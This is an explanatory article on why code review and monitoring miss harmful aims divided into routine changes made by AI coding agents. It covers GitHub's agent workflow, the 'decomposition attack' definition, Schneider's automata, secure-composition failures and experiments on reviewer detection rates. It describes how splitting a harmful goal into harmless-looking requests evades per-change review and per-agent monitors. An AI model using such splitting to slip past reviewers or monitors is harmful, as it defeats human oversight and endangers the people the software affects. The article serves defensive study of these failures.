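# Why code review struggles to detect harmful work spread across ordinary software tasks done by AI agents

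## What code review checks and where coding agents enter it

Code review is the inspection of a proposed change to software before a project accepts it. A programmer submits a change to a shared code base, which the hosting site GitHub calls a pull request. A colleague reads it, asks questions, and approves it or sends it back. The colleague mostly reads the diff, the list of lines the change adds and removes. The practice descends from the formal inspections that Fagan set out in 1976, in which a group worked through code line by line in long meetings. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, describe the modern version as informal, tool-based, and a regular part of work at companies such as Microsoft and Google.

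The author of a change can now be a coding agent, an AI system that takes a task, edits files, runs commands and submits changes. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which a large language model calls tools to read and write files and run the tests, takes in the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition.

Reviewers usually judge changes one at a time, so they can miss a harmful aim that someone has divided among several routine tasks. Each change can look acceptable even though the changes are harmful in combination. Such a set of tasks or changes is a harmful sequence. Whether a project could notice one depends on the information available to each of its checks, which is easiest to see by following a single harmless change through them.

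### From task to release

Suppose a company sells concert tickets online, and customers abroad complain that the order page shows start times in the company's time zone. A developer writes a task asking an agent to show each time in the customer's own time zone, leave the stored data alone, and add a test. We'll use GitHub's Copilot cloud agent as the example because GitHub documents how it works in some detail.

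GitHub explains that its software combines the task with other relevant context into a prompt, the text the language model receives. The agent then works in a temporary environment where it can edit the code, run tests and run linters, which are programs that check style and simple errors. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent evaluates a task based on the prompt, and by default it can draw only on the repository (the project's store of files and their history) that the user named. It can read issues and old pull requests in that repository, but not customer complaints that nobody pasted in or anything else the developer knows but left out.

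Before handing over its work, the agent checks its new code for security vulnerabilities, passwords and keys left in the text, and outside components with known weaknesses. It tries to fix any problems it finds. It puts the result on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged.

The diff comes next. GitHub's *Branches* explains that a pull request compares the newest version of the branch with the most recent point it shares with the main version. For the ticket company, this might give forty new lines in two files. A colleague's edits from last week do not show up as changes because they are already part of the shared version. Leaving them out helps an honest reviewer, who would find other people's work distracting, but it also means the diff does not show how the forty lines relate to earlier changes.

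Automatic tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They can confirm, for example, that a concert at eight in Berlin appears as seven in London. But they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, and in this example the agent wrote the new test itself. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, describes how tests at Google run when the author asks for a review and again when the change enters the code base, and a failure blocks the change. GitHub is more careful with its agent. Its *Review output from Copilot* explains that, by default, automated workflows wait until a person has looked at the agent's change and allowed them to run, because a workflow may have access to secrets.

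Static analysis inspects code without running it, usually by matching rules or tracing data. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* explains how the company's analysis tool, CodeQL, traces data. CodeQL builds a graph whose nodes are the parts of the program that carry values and whose edges are the routes values can take between them. A "local" analysis stays inside one function, while a "global" one follows values across the whole program and takes more time. CodeQL can also track values computed from other values. If *x* comes from an untrusted source and the program computes *y* = *x* + 1, then *y* counts as untrusted too. In the ticket example, CodeQL could follow the name of a time zone from the customer's browser to the database and raise an alert if the program used it unsafely there.

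The tracing stops where a library's source code is unavailable, and some behaviour is determined only when the program runs. According to *Source Code Analysis Tools*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, such tools also have difficulty detecting authentication and access control problems, and they raise many false alarms. GitHub's *Code scanning alerts* states that a pull request displays an alert only if every line the alert identifies is in that pull request's diff. An alert that also involves older lines appears in a fuller list for the whole branch, which the reviewer has to open separately, according to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*. GitHub also scans the main version periodically, so the alert is not lost, but the pull request doesn't show it to the person deciding on the change.

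The human reviewer has the widest view of anyone so far. GitHub's *Pull requests* lists the description and discussion, the branch's history, the test results, the diff and the scan findings as available on the page. When an agent makes the change, each commit (a saved step in the work) also names the person who started the task as co-author and links to a log of the agent's session. A reviewer who follows the link can find out what the developer asked for, but it is harder to find out why. Bacchelli and Bird, who watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, heard repeatedly that the hardest part of a review is understanding the reason for the change. One developer complained that people can describe one thing while doing "many more of them".

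After approval, the change merges into the main version. A project can require approving reviews and passing checks before the merge, although administrators can often bypass this requirement. The requirement also doesn't ensure that reviewers read the change closely. Sadowski and colleagues list six steps of review, which end when a single change enters the code base. Release comes last. They write that Google's release tool packages and deploys programs "containing a series of changes", so the customer receives the changes in combination.

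### What reviewers look for

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that practitioners mainly expect review to improve code and find defects, and to a lesser extent to share knowledge and support learning. Of the 873 programmers who answered the Microsoft study's survey in 2012, 44% ranked finding defects as their top reason to review and 39% ranked improving the code first.

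Actual reviews looked rather different. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 29% proposed improvements such as clearer names or the removal of unused code, while 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Five comments were about security. These counts show where reviewers' attention went, but they don't measure a miss rate, the share of harmful items that a check approves, because they don't show how many defects there were to find.

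Reviewers seem to need reminding to consider security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners an open question about what they focus on, and 9 mentioned security. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said that they always consider it. The second figure is probably too high, since few people like to admit ignoring something they have just been told is important. Several respondents also blamed the format of code review. One wrote that reviews give "only a limited view of an application", when a security flaw may come from how separate parts interact.

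All of this concerns honest mistakes. Google's account of its review tool lists a "foundation of trust" among the guiding principles, and gives as an example that authors may deal with minor comments without another round of checking. This trust is sensible for most teams, because treating every colleague as a suspect would make review slow and unpleasant. In the Microsoft study, managers wanted nobody to make changes "secretly" that might break the code, though they worried more about breakage than sabotage. Monperrus, who wants to abolish mandatory human review, still judges it by the usual goals of finding defects and security weaknesses, enforcing style and sharing knowledge, which do not include catching a dishonest author.

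### Mistakes, planted flaws and harmful programs

Computer security has long distinguished error from malice. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 real flaws and proposed a way to classify them. According to *Seven Pernicious Kingdoms*, a later classification, the scheme considers how a flaw entered the system, when it entered and where it sits. In terms of how it entered, a flaw is either inadvertent or intentional, and an intentional flaw may be malicious or not. The category of intentional but non-malicious flaws covers weaknesses that follow directly from a feature somebody wanted.

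In the ticket example, an author might forget to check the text that arrives from the customer's browser, or might leave the check out on purpose. The diff would be identical. A reviewer who spots the missing check will ask for a repair in either case, but cannot tell from the code alone whether the omission was deliberate. Reviewers therefore normally treat a planted flaw as an honest mistake and don't investigate further once it is fixed.

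Software whose whole purpose is harmful need not contain a flaw at all. A program that secretly records what people type may be tidy, free of vulnerabilities and able to pass all its tests. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports a related objection to the 1994 scheme, which had included viruses, on the grounds that the flaw is a defect in the system and not the virus itself. The objection is right, and it matters in practice because tools that search for weaknesses look for ways a program could fail its owner, and spyware can work exactly as its owner intends. Malicious code inside a product can still be classed as a weakness. MITRE's *Embedded Malicious Code*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, covers a product containing code that "appears to be malicious in nature". Because that definition depends on appearance, it offers little help with a change that looks ordinary.

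### Who gives the task and who checks the result

How much stands in the way of a harmful sequence depends on the position of the person who gives the agent its tasks.

An insider has write access to the organisation's repository. GitHub's agent responds only to people with write access, so an insider can direct it openly. Someone else normally reviews the result. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who requested the agent's work, so an insider cannot meet the requirement alone. However, the reviewer is a colleague and presumes the insider is acting in good faith.

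Outside contributors to a project, typically an open-source one, copy it, change the copy without needing anyone's permission, and propose the result to the maintainers, the people who look after the original. The maintainers may never have met the contributor and may know very little about how the code was written. GitHub notes that when a developer works with an AI assistant on a local machine, the decisions made along the way are "untracked and lost to time unless committed". If those decisions aren't committed, the maintainers judge the finished diff and whatever description the contributor chose to write.

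Code review offers the least protection when a person uses an agent in their own project. The same person sets the rules, gives the tasks and accepts the results, and there may be no independent reviewer. GitHub tells users to review and test what the agent produces, but that only helps if the user wants safe software. The agent's automatic scans still run, but they look for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords, so they protect the project and not the people its owner might use it against. The remaining checks are the AI provider's, such as the model refusing a task or a monitor, which is a separate system that reads the agent's record of messages and actions and flags suspected harm.

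A planted flaw is mainly a danger in other people's projects, where a reviewer has a chance to find it. Better code review would help there, but it would do little to stop harmful programs, which are more likely to be built in projects that nobody else reads.

### What agents change

People could divide up harmful work long before coding agents existed, but they had to write the code themselves or give the pieces to other programmers. A programmer who receives several related requests in a month may start to wonder what they are for, and can ask, refuse or tell someone.

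An agent is less likely to make the connection, partly because of how the products divide up work. GitHub's agent works in one repository and on one branch at a time, opens exactly one pull request for each task, and stops after 59 minutes. GitHub recommends breaking longer work into smaller, more focused tasks, and says that clear, well-scoped prompts give better results. This is sound engineering advice, and conscientious users who follow it also produce a string of small tasks, so a reviewer can't tell from the splitting alone whether the work is harmful.

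Agents also have limited memory of earlier tasks. GitHub offers an optional memory feature, still in preview, that lets its agent keep useful details about a repository from one task to the next. An agent without such a feature may begin each task without remembering the last one. It can read the code from earlier tasks, and often the old pull requests, but it needs a reason to look. Even an agent that remembers details about a repository may not know what one person has been asking for and why. An agent may therefore do each task competently without ever having the information that would show the work's purpose.

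In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that agents produce changes faster than people can review them, so approval becomes a formality. This is a position paper with no new measurements. It proposes using independent agents as reviewers, with humans for the risky cases, which raises the question of what those agents would see. In support of the concern about volume, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, cite studies of project records in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review.

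Reviewers ordinarily consider an author's track record and knowledge of that part of the code. These are weaker grounds for trust when an agent wrote the change. Rahman and colleagues point out that responsibility for such a change may be spread over the person who wrote the prompt, the person who submitted the result and the maintainers who will have to support it. A reviewer with doubts about the time-zone change could once have asked its author what a puzzling line was for. Now the developer who requested the change may never have read that line, and the agent that wrote it may have had only the task description to work from.

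## Why approving each change does not settle whether the sequence is harmful

A reviewer's approval of a change covers only that change. People naturally treat a series of approvals as a judgement on the finished program, an inference that is sometimes sound but often isn't. Computer scientists worked out much about when it holds well before coding agents existed, mostly by studying programs as they run.

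### A formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a harmful sequence for the requests that a user sends to an AI agent. (Their own term is "decomposition attack".) They write *H* for the set of all harmful or disallowed aims, and *h* for one aim in that set. The user splits *h* into an ordered list of *k* smaller requests, numbered *q*₁ to *q*ₖ. The list has to meet two conditions:

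*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*

*q*ᵢ ⊭ *h*, for every *i* from 1 to *k*

The sign ∪ joins the requests, so the left side of the first line means all of them together. The logic sign ⊨ here means "is enough to achieve", and a stroke through it means "is not enough to achieve". Under this definition, the requests together achieve the harmful aim, but no single request does. To apply the definition to code review, we can let each *q* stand for a change instead of a request.

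The second condition only rules out a single request that does all the harm. The first five requests out of seven may already be enough. When the requests are taken in order, one request always makes the set received so far sufficient for the first time, and the data that Pramod and colleagues use mark that request. A reviewer who knew everything that came before it, and knew what to look for, would therefore have a specific request to reject.

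Pramod and colleagues have a deliberate user in mind, but the two conditions concern only what the requests achieve. Two honest developers could meet them by accident if each made a sensible change and the two changes together exposed private data. The notation is also a little imprecise, because joining the requests with ∪ ignores their order, which can affect whether a series of actions does harm.

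### Reading, then sending

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives an example of a policy in which order matters. To keep private data from leaking out of a computer, the policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Schneider's version applies to every file, but we'll apply it only to protected files, such as a list of customers' addresses, which leaves the logic unchanged.

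The policy allows a program to read a protected file, to send a message, or to send a message and then read a protected file. It forbids only sending a message after reading a protected file.

A check with no memory cannot match the policy exactly, because it evaluates one action at a time and must treat identical actions the same way. If it permits sending, it also permits the send that follows a read. Banning sending would stop the violation but also block every harmless message, and banning reads of protected files would similarly hinder anyone who needs them.

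Schneider's solution is an automaton, an abstract machine with a set of states and rules for moving between them. This one needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where the program may send, and moves to the second when the program reads a protected file. The second state has no rule that accepts a send, so the automaton stops the program if it tries to send.

| What the program does | The policy | Memoryless check that permits sending | Memoryless check that bans sending | Two-state automaton |
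|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it | Allows it |
| Reads | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Sends, then reads | Allows it | Allows it | Stops the send | Allows it |
| Reads, then sends | Forbids it | Allows it | Stops the send | Stops the send |

The automaton stores only a single yes or no, so detecting a harmful combination doesn't necessarily take much storage or intelligence. Basin et al. (2012) include access rules that depend on past actions among the policies this kind of monitor can enforce. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, describes automata that can suppress a single action or insert new ones, as well as stop the program.

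### What the automaton needs

Someone first has to state the policy. The automaton has a rule about reading and sending because a person decided that this combination was dangerous, and it would ignore any other dangerous combination. The rule is also only a substitute for the real concern, that private data might leak. A program that reads the address list and then requests the weather forecast breaks the rule without leaking anything. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks always enforce a substitute that is stricter than the absence of leaks.

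The automaton also has to detect both events. This is hard because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target", as Schneider puts it. Whoever writes the policy has to find every way to send and every way to read, and include them all in the definitions of those events. If a definition omits one, the automaton will miss any event that happens that way.

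Finally, something has to link the two events. The automaton's state does this as long as it survives from the read to the send and the program can't alter it. Schneider suggests that a large system could divide its policies among its machines, with a separate automaton on each, and says this is attractive when all the events relevant to a policy occur in one place. But if one machine reads and another sends, each local automaton observes only permitted behaviour.

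A reviewer who judges a change from its diff is much like the check without memory. The comparison is inexact because a reviewer reads a program's text, while the automaton monitors the program as it runs. Reviewers can also look up earlier changes to the code base but, like an agent, they need a reason to do so.

### When separate approvals do add up

Approving changes one at a time can settle whether a sequence is harmful, at least for some kinds of harm, if each approval checks the whole program. Suppose a project writes down a property its program must have, such as never sending a message after reading a protected file. If the program has that property today, and the project accepts a change only if the program still has it with the change included, then the program will have it after any number of accepted changes.

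This is an invariance argument, a standard tool in the theory of programs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) notes that such arguments can prove safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. The paper discusses the steps of a running program, but the same reasoning applies to a series of edits.

In ordinary review, nobody has written down the property that the whole program should have, and nobody checks the program for it. Ten approvals therefore establish only that each of the ten changes looked reasonable on its own.

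Combining checks helps only with what those checks cover. Schneider shows that several monitors watching the same program together enforce all of their policies, so a project can build a complicated policy out of simple ones. But if one monitor limits the size of messages and another restricts who may open a file, the program can satisfy both and still send out the address list. Adding reviewers who all ask the same question about the same diff has a similar limit, though a second reader may notice something the first missed.

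### Secure parts and an insecure whole

In the cases so far, nobody checked the right property. Some properties are harder to verify, because every part of a system can have them while the whole does not.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) studies systems that handle both secret and public information, where someone who sees only the public side should learn nothing about the secret side. In one example, two components process secret jobs, and a public user can send either one a command to cancel. A component replies "nothing to cancel" only when it has no secret job in progress, and then only half the time. If each component is fast enough to always finish its secret work before the command arrives, the reply appears half the time whatever the secret user does, so the public user learns nothing.

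When the two components are connected so that each passes its finished jobs to the other, a secret job circulates between them, and one of them always holds it. If there is no secret job, both components reply "nothing to cancel" a quarter of the time, but if there is one, they never both give that reply. A public user who gets that reply from both therefore knows that there is no secret job. McLean puts the leak at about 0.17 bits for each symbol sent, although neither component leaks anything on its own.

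McLean finds that several secrecy properties survive when one component only passes its output to the next, but that feedback from the second component to the first breaks some of them. Separability, a strict property, survives both arrangements. It requires any secret activity to be compatible with any public activity, so it suits only systems in which public events have no effect on secret ones.

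The more recent *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (Rafnsson and Sabelfeld) found the same problem in the secrecy condition that tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce. This condition lets secrets affect whether a program's public work makes progress. Two programs that satisfy it can form an insecure system when they run side by side and each keeps getting its turn. A stricter condition, which doesn't let secrets affect that progress, still holds when programs are combined. Secure parts can therefore make a secure whole, but someone has to choose a property that still holds after combination and accept the restrictions that come with it.

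Clarkson and Schneider explain why secrecy differs from the rule about reading and sending. We can check that rule on a single run of the program by looking for a read followed by a send. Secrecy requires comparing runs, because a public output reveals a secret only if the output would have been different, or less likely, had the secret been different. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty.

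Suppose a service must keep its average response time over all runs below one second. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are, so nobody can tell by examining that run alone.

A program can also violate a hyperproperty by losing behaviour. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that the secret must not affect the possible outputs. If a programmer removes the first two options, the new version does nothing the old one could not do, but it outputs the secret every time. A reviewer who judged this change safe because it adds no new behaviour would be wrong.

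These results show that concluding a whole system is secure because every part is secure requires a supporting argument about the property and how the parts connect. The results concern running systems, and mostly secrecy, and they don't estimate how often separate changes to ordinary software combine badly. *Secure Composition of Systems and Policies*, a research project description from SoS-VO, reports that attacks exploiting interactions between components have occurred in web browsers, networks and other software.

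### What Rice's theorem rules out

The invariance argument assumed that a project could tell whether its program has a given property. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, there is "no effective general method" for deciding which programs have it. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as whether it is longer than forty lines, which anyone can check.

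Slides from a Brown University course outline an informal proof that we can adapt to sending messages. The proof assumes a tool that can always determine correctly whether a program will ever send a message. Given another program that sends no messages and may run forever, we could write a new program that runs it and, if it finishes, sends one message. The new program sends a message exactly when the original finishes, so the tool could also determine whether the original finishes. Turing proved that no method can do that for every program, so the tool can't exist.

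*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a version of Rice's theorem for program analyzers and verifiers. An analyzer has to discover true statements about a program, while a verifier checks a statement that somebody supplies. The theorem limits both, but analysis is harder. This is a good reason for a project to write down which harms it is worried about before it asks anyone to look for them.

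Programs can still be checked. Rice notes that special methods will exist for particular cases, and his theorem excludes only a method that is always right, always finishes and works on every program. A tool can give up one of these requirements. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that a tool that approximates in the right way can cover every possible run, so if it reports that no private data reaches the network, none does. But the tool will sometimes flag a harmless program because it couldn't rule the problem out.

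Another approach is proof-carrying code, which Schneider describes. The author supplies a proof that the program obeys a policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is hard. A recipient who rejects every program without a valid proof will reject some good ones, but doesn't need a method that works on every program.

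Rice's theorem applies to a single change as much as to a long series, so it doesn't explain why harmful sequences are especially hard to detect. It does imply that a tool guaranteed never to miss a harmful program must sometimes raise a false alarm or give no answer.

### Why the code does not settle its purpose

Even if we had an analysis tool that could predict everything a program would ever do, we might not know whether the program was harmful.

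A program that copies a company's customer records to an outside server every night could be a backup or a theft. It is a backup if the company rents the server and its managers asked for the copy, and theft if an employee rents the server and nobody else knows about it. The code can be identical in both cases, because a server's address doesn't show who controls it. A check that looks only at the code must then give the same answer for both, and will be wrong about one of them. The check is missing facts about who controls the server and whether the company agreed to the copy. This problem is separate from Rice's theorem, because the program's behaviour is already clear.

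Formal security partly solves this by recording some of those facts. In Schneider's model of access control, a list shows which person holds which right over which object. An operation can go ahead if the requester holds the necessary right, so the same operation can be allowed for one person and forbidden to another. Only someone with control over an object can grant rights to it. A comparable record for the nightly copy would show who owns the server and which manager approved the transfer, so a reviewer could tell the authorised backup from the theft.

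Authorisation does not show purpose, however. An employee who runs the company's backups is allowed to copy the records but may be planning to sell them, and that plan would not appear in any list of permissions. Any evidence of it would be in what the employee said, what else they asked for, and what happened to the copy afterwards. There may be none at the time of the review, because the employee may not yet have decided whether to sell the records.

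Code can offer clues about its purpose. If a backup program conceals what it is copying, a reviewer should ask why. Some programs have so few legitimate uses that their code is strong evidence of what somebody wants them for. But sometimes even the assembled program looks acceptable, and any grounds for suspicion have to come from outside the code.

Pramod and colleagues also write that the probability of a harmful aim is close to zero for a monitor that has only the latest message, and approaches one when the monitor has the earlier messages too. This is true when the history leaves only one plausible explanation. But if every request fits a backup as well as it fits a theft, a longer history of such requests need not raise the probability of a harmful aim.

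### Could reviewers read everything together?

The obvious response is that reviewers should read changes as a group instead of one by one, and there are good reasons to do so. By definition, the changes in a harmful sequence are together enough to cause the harm, so a reviewer who reads all of them has the whole mechanism in view. In the example of reading and sending, seeing both events and their order was enough. Pramod and colleagues also report that monitors shown a whole conversation caught more harmful sequences than one shown single messages, although they cite an experiment in which more history alone was not sufficient.

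It can be difficult to decide which changes to review together, because the pieces may sit in different repositories or pass through different agents. If each agent handles one piece, no single agent's record contains the harmful aim, and Pramod and colleagues point out that monitoring each agent separately then works no better than reading single messages. Where one agent assigns work to the others, Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring that agent's record, because it contains every request. This works only if the organisation doing the checking has access to the record.

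Even within one repository, the relevant changes are mixed in with many others. A project that merges 1,000 changes in a month has 499,500 possible pairs of changes and about 166 million possible groups of three. A reviewer wouldn't check these one at a time, and reading the finished program in a sense covers them all. But the counts give a rough idea of how many interactions the reviewer would have to notice or dismiss, nearly all of them innocent.

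Repeated reading is expensive, too. Pramod and colleagues calculate the cost of an AI monitor whose operator pays for each word it reads. If there are 100 changes of equal length, reading each one once costs 100 units in total. Rereading all the changes so far whenever a new one arrives costs 1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 100, or 5,050 units. This cost grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. They add that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor doesn't have to look at every step. Rereading after every tenth change would cost 550 units, but a harmful combination could then enter the main version, and perhaps reach customers, before the next reading.

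Keeping a running summary would take even less work. The two-state automaton never re-reads anything because its policy specifies in advance the one fact it will need later, and it stores that fact. A reviewer looking for harm in general has no such guidance and can't know what to write down. Pramod and colleagues call *H*, the set of harmful aims, "unknowable in advance", so any list of rules drawn from it will be incomplete. A project's maintainers can still name the few outcomes they fear most, such as customer records leaving the company, and keep notes on every change relevant to them. For the nightly copy, the reviewer would also have to record who controls the server, which they can't learn by reading more code.

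## Experiments with human reviewers

A reviewer has to be able to recognise harm in code to notice that several changes are harmful in combination. Controlled experiments measure how often developers recognise it in a fairly easy case, when the whole flaw is in the one change they are reading. The researchers insert the flaws themselves, so they know how many there are and can calculate a miss rate.

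In most of these experiments, volunteers read a diff in a web browser and leave comments as they would at work, without knowing what the researchers are studying. The researchers then check whether any comment identifies an inserted flaw.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 volunteers a 160-line code change that let people register for a web service. About 71% of them had at least three years of professional experience. The change had two security flaws: it wrote users' private details to an error log when a database operation failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

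The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. One group received an ordinary request to review the code. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items chosen to fit this change.

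| What reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the error-log flaw | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure in the table, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

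In ordinary reviews, participants missed one flaw 97% of the time and the other 79% of the time. The security instruction alone reduced these rates to 54% and 39%.

Of the 33 reviewers given no security instruction, 8 (24%) found at least one of the two flaws, compared with 84 of the 117 (72%) in the three instructed groups. That threefold increase is a large effect for a measure that takes so little effort. The paper describes the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. The odds were 84 to 33 with an instruction and 8 to 25 without one, a ratio of about eight.

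This is good evidence that attention matters, because random assignment should have given the groups similar knowledge on average. The reviewers' own accounts mostly agree. When asked why they had missed the error-log flaw, nine reviewers in the uninstructed group said they had been concentrating on something other than security, six said they had overlooked the code, and four said they lacked the knowledge. The only person in that group who found the flaw worked at a bank that warns its staff about private data in logs.

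However, an instruction can't give reviewers knowledge they don't have. Lack of knowledge or experience was the most common reason uninstructed reviewers gave for missing the weak password protection, and seven of the instructed reviewers who missed it gave the same reason. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and decided it was "a good choice".

The researchers measured whether reviewers found the two flaws, but not how many harmless lines they flagged. A team that asked for a security review of every change would also want to know the false-alarm rate, since someone has to deal with each objection.

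### What checklists added

The checklists made no measurable difference once reviewers had been told to look for security problems. This is surprising, because both lists had items pointing to the two flaws, and the tailored list contained little else. An experiment with about 40 people in each group can easily miss a difference of ten percentage points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

A few reviewers said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others already knew about the weakness in MD5 and didn't need the reminder, and the checklist didn't help some who didn't know about it. A checklist is most useful to someone who has the knowledge but forgets to apply it, and the security instruction may already have helped most of those people.

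Checklists may work better for other kinds of errors. A University of Zurich study found that they can make the search for errors in code more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. This is compatible with the result of *Less is More*, which tested only whether adding a checklist to an instruction helps reviewers find security flaws.

The tailored checklist was also an ideal case, because its writers knew which flaws the change contained. A checklist for harmful sequences could list only outcomes a project's maintainers already worry about, and each item would help only if the reviewer could connect it to code in the diff.

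### When reviewers know there is a flaw

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how much depends on reviewers' knowledge. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a change to a program for managing employees' holidays. The change had two versions, both about 140 lines long, that failed to check some of what users entered. One allowed SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The other accepted negative numbers that gave users an unfair advantage. The same principle would fix both flaws, but only the first is associated with a well-known attack.

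Reviewers were much better at finding the flaw that had a well-known attack. The researchers suggest that reviewers notice a familiar pattern in the code, but without one they have to work out how somebody might misuse the program. Few harmful sequences of tasks are likely to resemble a textbook example, so working out possible misuse is probably the more relevant skill.

After the first review, the researchers told all participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 participants (41%) never did. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because these participants knew that about 140 lines of code contained a security flaw, and those lines included everything they needed to find it.

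The improvement after the warning is harder to interpret because people received the warning and a second chance to read the code at the same time. No comparison group reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading. The 2022 experiment avoided this problem by giving different instructions to different groups before anyone read the code.

People who reviewed code often, or who thought about security while writing their own, were also better at finding the flaws in the 2021 experiment. The researchers couldn't assign those habits at random, so this doesn't show that more practice would make a given reviewer better. Training is still an obvious thing to try. In the survey by Braz and Bacchelli, two thirds of respondents said their companies did not provide security training, and 44 of the 182 named lack of training and knowledge as a challenge in reviewing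 for security.

### Complexity and the author's label

The 2021 and 2022 experiments predate today's coding agents. A more recent experiment tested whether reviewers decide differently when they believe an AI wrote the code and whether complex code makes them more likely to accept mistakes.

On GitHub and similar sites, people can respond to a review comment by proposing replacement code, which others accept or reject with a single action. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included such a proposal. The code was simple or complex, and a label attributed the proposal to a human or an AI. They took account of whether the proposal was correct, so they could distinguish accepting a bad proposal from rejecting a good one.

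Participants accepted incorrect proposals more often when the code was complex. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that one at least as large would appear less than one time in twenty if complexity had no effect. Significance does not measure the size of an effect, so a project can't use this result alone to estimate how many more mistakes to expect.

The label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but simply marking a change as AI-written seems unlikely to make reviewers much better at judging it.

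Rahman and colleagues compare this result with two smaller experiments. Huang and colleagues (2020) showed code to 37 students, who accepted changes slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. The machine was an automated repair tool that predated the current generation of language models. In a study of 28 participants, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that developers who knew a language model had written some code put more effort into certain kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

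These findings don't necessarily conflict. Tang's participants had a reason to examine the code at length because they were repairing it, while Singh's were deciding whether to accept a ready-made proposal. Developers may also be warier of AI-written code, as Rahman's survey respondents said they were, and still reach the same decisions about it.

The complexity result has less clear implications for harmful sequences. Dividing a large task into small changes should make each change simpler to read, so a reviewer may judge each one more accurately. But the relationships between the changes can remain complex, and a reviewer who sees one change at a time never has to work through them. Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the code under review, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of complex relationships between changes.

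### Where reviewers look

Reviewers also have to divide their attention within a change. Review tools usually list files in alphabetical order, and most people begin at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order affects what reviewers find. They asked 106 participants to review a change with five short files, with one ordinary bug in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped those two files for about half the participants.

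One bug was a condition that left out a case described in the documentation. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last, a 64% reduction in the odds of finding it. The other bug was a missing command, which let the program run on into the next case. Participants found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% of the time in the last, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

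Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, which supports the attention explanation. Yet about three quarters of them said that a bug's position had not affected whether they found it, so reviewers may not notice their attention declining.

*Does Order Matter?* (2026), a later study of the same subject, reports the earlier result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected. This confuses odds with probability and omits the bug for which there was no clear effect. The later study does usefully distinguish review activity from review effectiveness. Fregnan and colleagues also found, across 219,476 pull requests, that later files receive fewer comments, but reviewers can comment many times on a file and still miss its most serious flaw.

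Comments from an AI reviewer can also direct a human reviewer's attention. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that people who started from an AI model's review concentrated on the places it had pointed out, and identified no more high-severity problems than people who reviewed without it. People who read an AI reviewer's comments may therefore be less likely to check the places it overlooked.

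A comment about one bug doesn't always distract reviewers from others, however. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which a comment about one bug reminded reviewers of a type of bug they didn't usually look for, without making them overlook the rest. Spadini and colleagues had expected the reviewers to look for similar bugs and miss different ones.

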